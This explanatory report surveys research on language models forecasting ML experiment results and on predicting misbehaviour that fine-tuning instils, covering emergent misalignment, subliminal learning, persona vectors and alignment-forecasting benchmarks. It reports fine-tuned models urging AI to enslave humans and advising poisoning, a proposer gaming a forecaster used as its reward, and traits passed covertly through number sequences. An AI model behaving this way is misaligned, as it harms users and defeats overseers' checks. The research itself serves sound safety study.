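Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, asked language models for rankings because the models had been unreliable at forecasting absolute scores in early trials. Their selector picks one of 15 candidate programs at each step of an agent's search. This raised the agent's average score on 20 machine-learning tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. The score rose to 0.729 when the selector could also run small pilot experiments before choosing.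 Running all 15 candidates and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748, but only because the researchers did not count the time spent on the other 14. Forecasts alone achieved about 40 per cent of that gain, and forecasts combined with pilot experiments achieved 70 per cent.

### Forecasting how much a score will change

Bansal and colleagues asked language models to predict an experiment's numerical result. They first had GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 propose and implement 288 changes to programs for eight past competitions. They asked for improvements in half of the cases and, in the other half, for changes that a competent researcher might try in good faith but that would make the score worse. After excluding failures, the researchers had 269 changes with measured outcomes.

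Five language models then predicted the score after each change. To compare competitions with different scoring rules, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes in that competition. The slope in the table is that of a line fitted to the predicted score changes as a function of the actual ones.

| Predictor | R² | Slope | Correct direction (per cent) |
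|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69 |

Many changes had almost no effect, so the direction of their measured effects may have been due to chance. Every model did better when the researchers left out changes with effects smaller than 0.25σ. However, asking for harmful changes as well as helpful ones widens the range of outcomes, which tends to raise R². An agent choosing among its own best ideas would face a narrower range, which would probably make the task harder.

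Accuracy varied greatly between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for detecting abusive comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a table of artificial data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. A developer with a new problem therefore can't assume the average figure will apply.

Opus 5.5 closely predicted the effect of one change but got the direction of another wrong. In a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza will be granted, Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column indicating whether the data name the person who gave the pizza. This column nearly reveals the answer, and it improved the score by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a gain of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 had predicted a decline of 0.54σ. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra, instructed to make the score worse, proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on the weights of a classifier that supplies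 the starting point for further training. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

Differences in how models implement an idea explain little of the forecasting error. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within 0.25σ for 58 of them. But the researchers ran each change only once, so they don't know how much the results vary by chance, and chance may account for part of the variation that Opus 5.5 failed to explain. *TasteVal* estimates the unavoidable error on its own tasks and finds that models have closed half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and that minimum.

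### How much the top-ranked idea gains

The rule that the top-ranked idea gives √R² of the best idea's gain follows from a simple model in which forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves. If their correlation is positive, it equals √R². An idea whose forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast then has an expected outcome √R² × z standard deviations above the average outcome.

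Among ten ideas, the highest forecast and the best outcome are each on average 1.54 standard deviations above their means. The idea with the highest forecast therefore has an expected outcome √R² × 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For any number of ideas, its expected gain over the mean is √R² times that of the best idea.

If the outcomes of ten ideas have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best idea will be about 3.1 points above the average. Opus 5.5's forecasts have an R² of 0.49, whose square root is 0.7, so the idea it ranks highest would be about 0.7 × 3.1, or 2.2 points, above the average. Kimi K3's forecasts have an R² of 0.13, so its top-ranked idea would be about 1.1 points above the average.

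An agent needs to improve on its current program, and the average idea may make it worse. If the average idea lowers the score by 1 point, the best of the ten raises it by about 2.1 points, the one Opus 5.5 ranks highest by 1.2, and the one Kimi K3 ranks highest by only 0.1. A forecaster with a seemingly low R² can thus be useful, but a weak one may find almost no improvement.

The rule is approximate because the changes that Bansal and colleagues measured do not follow a bell curve. Most were close to zero and a few were very large. They also calculated the overall R² across eight competitions, whereas an agent normally chooses among ideas for one. The rule would give 62 per cent of the best gain with Opus 5.5's R² on dog breeds and 97 per cent with its R² on abusive comments.

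### Why cautious forecasts look like underestimates

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes. For changes that improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2σ on average.

A good forecaster with limited information should do some of this. If every outcome is the sum of two unrelated effects of similar size, and the forecaster can work out only one of them, the best possible forecast is that one effect. These forecasts would have an R² of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5, yet be right on average. When an outcome is very large, both effects were usually large, and the forecaster could foresee only one.

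The slope of outcomes as a function of predictions equals R² divided by the slope in the table. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80, so each extra σ in the forecast goes with only 0.8σ in the outcome. For the other four models the figure is between 0.62 and 0.72. Large forecasts therefore tend to exceed the changes that follow, even though the same models tend to underestimate large actual changes. An agent that runs the ideas with the highest forecasts should expect results that fall short of those forecasts.

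### Adding the results of past experiments

The predictors in the competitions saw only the current program and its score. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* tested how much a predictor gains from other experimental records. The researchers ran 2,653 experiments in nine environments, using about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Each environment was a reference model with a fixed recipe, budget and test. Each experiment changed part of that recipe, and a language model, usually Claude Opus 5, predicted how much the change would improve on the reference.

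The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual improvements. "Copying neighbours" is a baseline that predicts the median result of the most similar experiments in the records.

| Environment | Records in the prompt | Model without records | Copying neighbours | Model with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small OLMo 3 model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
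| Distillation for mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Average of these five | | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Average of five pretraining environments, records from the other four only | 244 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

Records from the same environment raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Some of this gain may come from looking up nearly identical experiments, since copying neighbours' results alone reached 0.78 in the OLMo 3 environment. The researchers removed near-duplicates of the test experiments from the records for the last row, which tests transfer between environments, but they don't mention doing so for the other rows.

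Records from other environments helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. The correlation rose in all five target environments, but in two the rise could be due to chance. The average error in the predicted improvement fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0122 bits per byte, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. These records apparently improved the ranking of improvements more than the estimates of their size.

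Such records can mislead if a forecast ignores what the change replaces, as happened with Muon, a recent optimiser. Similar changes involving Muon had mostly lowered the loss in the other environments, so copying neighbours predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte for a Muon variant in the environment based on Nanochat, a small open-source language model. But Nanochat's reference recipe already used Muon, and the change raised the loss by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, had predicted a rise of 0.035.

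### Choosing experiments with the forecasts

The researchers then had each method choose 3 of 16 experiments and measured its regret, which is the best improvement among all 16 minus the best among the chosen 3. If the best experiment improves the loss by 0.020 and the best of the chosen 3 improves it by 0.017, the regret is 0.003. Records from the same environment reduced regret by 58 per cent on average, and records from other environments by 52 per cent.

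These percentages exaggerate the practical benefit, because regret was already low without records. In the OLMo 3 environment, random choice had a regret of 0.0132 bits per byte, the model without records 0.0028, and the model with records 0.0007. Runs of the reference recipe with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0054. The improvement from records is therefore smaller than the variation between seeds, but the model's advantage over random choice is clearly larger than that variation, with or without records.

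Forecasting was also cheap, at about $6.30 to score 16 candidates, compared with about $127 to run one typical experiment. However, the 320 records in the prompt took roughly 5,700 GPU-hours to produce, assuming each used the average GPU time of an experiment in the OLMo 3 environment.

A longer trial imitated a research project of eight rounds. In each round, the forecaster chose three of sixteen new ideas and saw their measured results, which it could use in later rounds. The best improvement found by the end was 15.8 per cent larger when the forecaster started with 244 records from the same environment than when it started with none, and 11.6 per cent larger when it started with records from other environments. The forecaster that started with none built up its own records, which may have narrowed the gap. The researchers repeated the trial five times, always with the same small OLMo 3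 model.

### When another model learns to please the forecaster

A model trained on a forecaster's predictions can learn to exploit the forecaster's mistakes, whereas a fixed list of candidates can't adapt to them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter model to propose better recipes for pretraining small language models. Running every proposal would have taken over a million GPU-hours, so the researchers used forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as the reward. The forecaster's prompt initially contained 100 real results. The researchers periodically ran some of the proposals it rated highest and added the outcomes to the prompt.

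The researchers checked how often the forecaster ranked two proposals correctly, using tasks on which it had no records. With updated records, it was right for 61 to 69 per cent of pairs throughout training. In a version that kept the original 100 records, accuracy fell from 72 per cent after 16 training steps to 37 per cent after 128, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The two versions had different proposals, so the researchers also used both sets of records to score the same proposals. At step 96, accuracy was 46 per cent with the original records and 61 per cent with the updated ones.

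One change to the Nanochat recipe shows how a forecaster can become worse than chance. The change altered how many tokens the model processes before each weight update, and none of the original records covered it. The forecaster predicted a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25, but real runs on the test tasks corresponded to about −1.46. With fixed records, the share of Nanochat proposals with this change rose from about 30 to 79 per cent by step 64. The more often the proposer used an overrated change, the more often the forecaster preferred the worse of two proposals. In the version with updates, the researchers ran seven proposals that included the change, and five made the model worse. The forecast then dropped to −1.66, and the share fell to 8 per cent.

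When the researchers collected new records by running randomly chosen proposals instead of the most highly rated ones, the trained proposer's average improvement on the test tasks fell from 0.017 to 0.011 bits per byte. One of the random runs happened to show a gain from replacing part of the attention mechanism in an OLMo 3 model. The forecaster began to reward this change, and the proposer used it in more than half of its OLMo 3 proposals on the test tasks, where it increased the loss on average.

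The forecasts were still useful for training when the updates were well chosen. The trained model's proposals produced an average improvement of 0.017, compared with 0.0065 for proposals by GPT-6 Sol, which had supplied the forecasts. The benefit was uneven, and on Nanochat the trained model's proposals made the loss slightly worse on average.

The version with fixed records is more relevant to an Oracle that cannot run anything. If the Oracle searched for the experiment it forecast to be most promising, it could easily settle on one it had overrated, and it would have no new results to correct the mistake.

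### Whether the models had already seen the answers

A model that read an experiment's result during training can repeat it without predicting anything. To guard against this, the study of published ideas required at least one idea in each test pair to have appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and limited its literature search to earlier papers. The study also tested unpublished ideas, whose results the model could not have read, but only in 33 comparisons.

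Zheng and colleagues argue that the programs in their test cannot be in any training data because AI agents wrote them for the study. The same is true of the changes that Bansal and colleagues tested. But both studies use past competitions, and a model's training data may include accounts of which methods worked well in them. Bansal and colleagues barred the models that implemented the ideas from looking up other people's solutions, but a predictor could still have learned such solutions in training. This would make forecasts more accurate on old competitions than on new problems. It might also explain part of the variation between competitions, although the researchers did not test that.

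Running new experiments is the best protection against a model having memorised the results. All 2,653 experiments in the nine research environments were new, and their records had not yet been released, so memorised results can't explain the correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 that Claude Opus 5 achieved without records. The model may have drawn on reading about similar experiments, which is a legitimate basis for a forecast but limits how well it can forecast experiments unlike those it has read about.

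### Remembered cases, reasoning and simulation

None of these predictors could have emulated the training run, because emulation needs the training data and they received at most a description or a small sample of it. In one test, Bansal and colleagues added a summary of the data and its first 20 rows, which improved only Opus 5.5's forecasts. The models must have combined knowledge of similar cases with reasoning about what a change would do.

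The effect of adding records of other runs suggests that similar cases matter a great deal, since an emulator would have no use for those results. In the OLMo 3 environment, adding records to Claude Opus 5's prompt at its lowest reasoning setting raised the Spearman correlation from 0.61 to 0.89. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting without records raised it only to 0.65. In a repeat of the test with 13 language models, the weakest model with records did slightly better (0.64) than the strongest without them (0.62).

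Bansal and colleagues found a larger benefit from reasoning. Between the lowest and highest settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for the two weaker models. Expressed as a correlation, Opus 5.5's improvement is from 0.59 to 0.70. That is nearly three times the gain from reasoning in the OLMo 3 environment, but less than half the gain there from records. (The two studies use different kinds of correlation, so the comparison is rough.)

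The findings are compatible because the forecasts in these studies require different kinds of knowledge. Bansal and colleagues supplied no records of other experiments, so their result doesn't show that reasoning can replace such records. Their predictors had the complete program and the exact edit, and careful reading of these can show a lot, such as that a new column reveals the answer. It is harder to deduce from code how much a different optimiser will lower the loss after billions of tokens, so the results of similar runs are more valuable for that kind of forecast.

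Other results fit this explanation. In the comparisons by Zheng and colleagues, where the predictor also read complete programs, reasoning before answering raised accuracy from 55.9 to 61.3 per cent. For the published ideas, where the predictor read only summaries, GPT-4.1 reached 77 per cent accuracy when fine-tuned on outcomes alone, but only 48 per cent when also fine-tuned on its own written reasoning. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1's reasoning was too poor to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about stronger models.

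Similarity alone does not explain the forecasts either. Copying neighbours worked fairly well within an environment, but across environments it did much worse than Claude Opus 5 without any records. The Muon case is one example of this difference. Tests by Zhao and colleagues support the same conclusion, because language models foresaw the effect of a change before it appeared in the learning curves. The models can adapt what they know to a new setting to some extent, but they can still get even the direction of an effect wrong, as with the Nanochat change that had no precedent in the records.

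## Predicting what behaviour a training set will instil

A score forecast covers something the developer already plans to measure, but alignment researchers often run an experiment to find out what else a model learns from its training data, such as a tendency to deceive. Two discoveries published in 2025 showed that the subject matter of the data can be a poor guide to these side effects. Newer methods predict them better than chance, but mainly for types of misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for.

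### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the result. The model wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but it also wrote that AI should enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. On a selection of open questions, 20 per cent of its answers were clearly misaligned, and on a larger set 5.9 per cent were. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

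The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* summarises their control experiments. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure answers when the users in the data had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. A predictor that looked only at the answers would therefore have predicted the same result with and without the educational requests, and been wrong in one case. The amount of data also mattered, since 500 different examples produced little misalignment.

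Before publication, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The respondents rated the actual results highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans, which suggests that few experts would have predicted them. But a surprise rating is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because someone who had given the result a 5 per cent chance and someone who had never thought of it could both call it highly surprising.

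### Details that change the effect

Later experiments reproduced emergent misalignment with other data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which led to malicious answers about 40 per cent of the time. Data without malicious content can also cause misalignment. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9 per cent), compared with 4.0 per cent in an earlier study of insecure code.

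Knowing that a dataset contains harmful medical advice isn't enough to predict how strong its side effects will be, because the form of the data matters as well as the content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote datasets in another format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into the output of a small computer program, and misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this turned out to be largely due to a difference in answer length.

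Harmless facts can also change a model's behaviour broadly, an effect called weird generalisation. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* gives the example of fine-tuning a model on a few innocuous questions and answers about a historical figure, where no single answer identifies the person. The model may then answer questions about ethics or everyday life as that person would.

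### Traits that pass through number sequences

The other discovery, by Cloud and colleagues, was subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the animal, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the sequences, and the student acquired the same preference. The preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not in their tests with independently initialised models.

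Gradient descent offers an explanation, which a model with two weights can illustrate. Suppose its score for owls rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step to raise that score increases the weights by 0.2 and 0.1. If the model's output on a number task rises by 1 and 2 respectively for each unit of those weights, the same step also raises that output by 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4.

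A student with the original weights now takes one step towards the teacher's new output on the number task. Its weights change by 0.1 × 0.4 × (1, 2), or 0.04 and 0.08. This raises its owl score by 2 × 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.16, although it has trained only on numbers. If u is the list of slopes for the trait and g the list for the number task, the change in the student's trait is

η²(g · u)²

for small steps. A square cannot be negative, so the number task may leave the trait unchanged but can't push it the other way. For a student with different starting weights, and therefore different slopes g′ and u′, the change is η²(g · u)(g′ · u′), which can have either sign. If its number output had slopes of 1 and −3, for example, matching the same rise of 0.4 would lower its owl score by 0.04.

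The slopes are properties of the models, so nobody can calculate the effect from the number sequences alone. Reading the sequences doesn't help much either. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a keyword search and GPT-4o's judgement on four datasets that carried hidden preferences, and both predicted no bias in any of them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, which would be odd if they encoded the trait as a readable message.

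### How much the shared start matters

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that transfer without a shared start is possible but usually weaker. The study used small language models whose random starting weights and pretraining data were known. For each kind of teacher and student, the table gives the share of student runs in which the probability of naming the target animal was higher than in every control run. The last column gives the median rise in that probability among those runs, in percentage points.

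| Teacher and student | Runs above all controls (per cent) | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

When both starting weights and data order differed, the typical rise was small, but the largest was 61 points. A forecaster therefore can't rule out transfer just because the two models are unrelated.

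In some models, part of the signal is simple enough to measure. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences by drawing each number at random, with the same frequencies as in the teacher's output. These sequences retained 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in four OLMo models. Comparing the teacher's number frequencies with those of an ordinary model could therefore show that something had changed, but a reader could not tell from the frequencies that the change concerned elephants.

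*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that transfer depends mostly on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Finding those positions requires access to the possible teachers. A student may also acquire traits similar to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour traits and found strong transfer within groups of similar traits. In practice, a forecaster may learn more by finding out which model generated the data, and what traits that model has, than by reading the data closely.

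### Projecting data onto a trait

Persona vectors, a method from Anthropic, predict the effect of fine-tuning from a model's activations. To find the vector for a trait such as sycophancy, researchers run the model with instructions that bring out the trait, then with instructions that suppress it. They average the activations at one layer for each set of runs and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, and projecting an activation onto it measures how far the activation lies along it.

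To screen a dataset, the researchers compare its answers with the answers the untrained model would give to the same questions. *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy* describes this comparison for eight fine-tuning datasets. If v is the persona vector, the projection difference is

average of (h_data − h_own) · v/|v|

where h_data is the activation for the answer in the dataset and h_own is the activation for the model's own answer. Suppose the direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8), and the average activations are (3, 4) for the dataset's answers and (2, 1) for the model's own. The projections are 5 and 2, so the difference is 3, and we would expect fine-tuning to strengthen the trait. Subtracting the model's own answers prevents the topic of the questions from distorting the result.

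VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* reports that the projection difference is highly predictive of how behaviour shifts after training. To compute it for a whole dataset, the model must write its own answers and read the dataset's, which together take about two-thirds as much compute as one pass of training if the answers are of similar length. Researchers can save more by using a sample of the data, testing many traits with the same activations, and not having to evaluate a trained model.

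The method also requires someone to name the trait in advance. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to relax this requirement for preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better. This technique uses the model's internal features to suggest which concepts separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so people can decide which concepts a model should learn.

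### Adding the data's average to the model

Wang and colleagues replace fine-tuning with a change to the untrained model's activations. They run the model on the training examples, average its activations at each layer, and add a multiple of that average while the model answers test questions:

ã = a + αh

Here a is the ordinary activation, h is the average over the training data, and α sets the strength. They then count how often the answers show the bias. The table shows the percentage of answers that name the target in their tests of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on the four datasets with hidden preferences.

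| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for the panda and the United Kingdom are close. For Reagan, the method correctly predicts a rise but greatly underestimates it, and for New York City it predicts the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, whereas someone making a real forecast would have to choose α without knowing the outcome. On the panda and New York datasets, the method took between 10 and 27 per cent of the GPU time of fine-tuning. The results do show that the untrained model's activations can contain information about a hidden preference that a reader of the data would miss.

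### Which questions bring out the misbehaviour

Even a model with emergent misalignment answers most questions normally. Li and colleagues found that they could partly predict which questions would get harmful answers. They recorded the model's activations for each test question before fine-tuning and measured their distance from the average activation for the questions in the training data. The closer a test question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

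This correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer that gave the best result for each model. A forecast about a single question, with the layer chosen beforehand, would probably be less accurate. The distance also depends only on the questions. In Betley's control experiment, the secure-code and insecure-code datasets had the same questions, so their distances would have been identical, although only the insecure code caused misalignment. The method can help to predict where misbehaviour will appear, but not whether training will cause any.

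*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar analysis using a fitted statistical model. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions in how well-behaved the answers were after fine-tuning.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked at whole subject areas. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one area, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as home repairs. The rates approximately follow

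Φ⁻¹(p_other) = a + b Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. For example, let a be −0.5 and b be 0.6. If half of the model's medical answers are unsafe, the formula predicts that 31 per cent of its answers about home repairs will be unsafe. If 84 per cent of the medical answers are unsafe, it predicts 54 per cent.

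For each pair of subject areas, the line was similar across most models and training settings. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four of the models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. The prediction still needs the rate in the area the model trained on, which one normally measures after training. That rate is probably easier to guess than the spillover, though, because one would expect a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice to give bad medical advice.

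How far a behaviour spreads beyond the training data can depend on which layers are trained. Unsafe behaviour spread less to other areas when training updated only the last three layers than when it updated only the first three. A forecaster who read the dataset but not the training code would miss this.

### Asking language models for the forecast

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test of behavioural forecasts, with over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make one kind of misbehaviour clearly more common. Some datasets contain deliberate misbehaviour, some are harmless, and others mix bad examples into ordinary training data. The final test used the five strongest models and datasets that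 had not been used to build the forecasters.

Chen and colleagues measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where misbehaviour increased than to a case where it did not. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models given 100 training examples and a description of the target model scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The target models scored 0.45 when predicting their own behaviour. The best language models' skill at forecasting scores evidently does not carry over to forecasting side effects.

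A system that split the forecast into parts reached 0.80. A language model samples and searches the dataset, writes a report on anything that might corrupt a model, and rates how strongly the data push towards a given misbehaviour. A second rating measures the strongest push towards any of the 16 kinds of misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the given misbehaviour increased in past runs and how often the target model already shows it.

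The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if misbehaviour increased and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Misbehaviour increased in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so a forecaster who always said 22 per cent would score about 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with the four inputs | 0.80 | 0.134 |
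| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| Open language model, fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| Always saying 22 per cent | 0.50 | about 0.17 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were worse than giving every case the same probability. The formula relied mainly on the rating for any kind of misbehaviour, so it seems better at identifying a generally corrupting dataset than at predicting which particular fault will appear.

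The outcomes come from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect behaviour in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. This usually lowered misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was within the margin of error in longer conversations with an automated auditor. They tested only fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples.

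Predicting how instilling one tendency affects another is harder. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude's forecasts correlated with the observed changes at about 0.21 to 0.35. The results of fine-tuning other models were better predictors, as was the effect of instructing the model to have the first tendency. Instructing the model requires no training, so it is a sensible baseline for any forecasting method. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself were only weakly related to its actual changes, and Chen's self-forecasts were no better than chance. Having the weights does not seem to enable today's models to predict how fine-tuning would change them.

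### Using the prompt as a rehearsal

A model can also rehearse fine-tuning by reading some of the training examples in its prompt and then answering an unrelated question. The evidence that this works is mixed, though it should work well if learning from a prompt always resembled gradient descent, as it does in some of the constructions described earlier. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 16 examples in the prompt led to misaligned answers between 1 and 24 per cent of the time, depending on the model and subject. But Betley and colleagues had found no such effect in GPT-4o with up to 256 examples of insecure code. Examples in the prompt also reproduced weird generalisation for some historical figures, but not for the original datasets on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. A normal answer after such a rehearsal is therefore not good evidence that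 fine-tuning would be safe.

One remedy is to train the model to rehearse more accurately. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model, each on a dataset of slightly harmful advice about a different subject, such as careers or finance. They then showed the original model examples from one subject and a question from another, and trained it to give the answer that the copy fine-tuned on the first subject had given. They used 50 subjects for this training and kept another 50 for testing.

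With a 4-billion-parameter model, the trained predictor estimated the harmfulness of the answers more accurately than ordinary prompting did, including for new subjects. It also did better than baselines that used real results but ignored either the training subject or the test subject. With a half-billion-parameter model, it did worse than those baselines. The method also had some success at predicting links between everyday preferences, such as wanting to be an artist and dealing with stress through creative activities.

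The researchers caution that people could guess most of these effects too. Someone who knows about emergent misalignment would easily expect it from training on another kind of bad advice. The researchers tried to reproduce effects that people would not foresee, but failed in models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they had no difficult cases on which to test the predictor.

### Surprises in the literature and surprises that nobody notices

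Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning show that confident predictions about behaviour can fail, but they don't show how often. Researchers are more likely to publish an unexpected result than an expected one. Suppose they run 1,000 fine-tuning experiments and 10 have surprising side effects. If they publish 8 of those 10 and 32 of the other 990, a fifth of the published experiments will have surprising side effects, compared with 1 per cent of all experiments.

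Some predictions about side effects also come true. Before anyone had tested the idea thoroughly, people had suggested that training a model on text about misaligned AI could make it misaligned. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that Tice and colleagues found such an effect in 2026. Correct predictions like this get less attention than surprises, so behaviour looks less predictable than it is.

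There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers can overlook a side effect. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley calls the discovery very lucky. He was studying whether a model could describe the code it had learned to write, and happened to ask how aligned it was with human values. Its low rating surprised him, and a colleague suggested checking whether the model really was misaligned. The question that first revealed the problem, at least in its final wording, gets a misaligned answer only about 5 per cent of the time. Someone who asked it ten times would have had about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

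An experiment that seemed to go as expected may have had a side effect that nobody tested for, so we can't determine the true rate of surprises from published experiments, or even whether the literature overstates it.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use training runs chosen before anyone knew their results. The organisers could draw them at random from the fine-tuning jobs that developers plan, and publish every outcome. Chen and colleagues held out models and datasets for testing, which prevents a forecaster from just remembering its training cases. But they designed many of the datasets to cause misbehaviour, so the 22 per cent in their test is a poor guide to how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong.

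Before training starts, forecasters would submit their probabilities and list any other side effects they expect. The organisers would then test for many kinds of behaviour, including some not disclosed to the forecasters. A single misalignment rate would not be enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one of them. Its benchmark measures eight behaviours separately, compares each fine-tuned model with a harmless control, and checks whether the model has merely become less capable.

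Each run would need to be repeated with several seeds, because behaviour can differ between them. The test should also include pairs of datasets that look the same to a reader but come from different teachers, and some of the students should share a starting model with the teacher. A forecaster that only reads the data could do no better than chance at telling such pairs apart. One that also examines the starting model might succeed, and comparing the two forecasters' results would show how much the weights improve prediction beyond reading the data alone.

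The test would need many runs if unforeseen side effects are rare. If 1 per cent of ordinary fine-tuning runs have one, a random sample of 300 runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them. Small fine-tuning runs are cheap enough to test 300, but the results might not apply to the long reinforcement learning runs that shape the most capable models.

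## How many runs a good forecaster saves

Language models now predict scores well enough to be useful, but not well enough to replace measuring them. A developer who relies on these forecasts still trains the most promising candidates, so the forecasts' value depends on how many other runs the developer can skip.

### Three runs instead of sixteen

Suppose a developer has sixteen ideas for improving a training recipe, and each takes 40 GPU-hours to test. Testing all of them takes 640 GPU-hours and finds the best. Testing only the three that a forecaster ranks highest takes 120 GPU-hours, but the best idea may not be among them.

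We can estimate the loss with the bell-curve model behind the √R² rule. The best of sixteen ideas is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows how good the best of three tested ideas is when the developer chooses the three in different ways. The last column shows how many randomly chosen ideas the developer would have to test to do about as well.

| How the developer picks three ideas | Best result, in standard deviations above the average idea | Share of the best possible gain (per cent) | Random tests needed |
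|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.85 | 48 | 3 |
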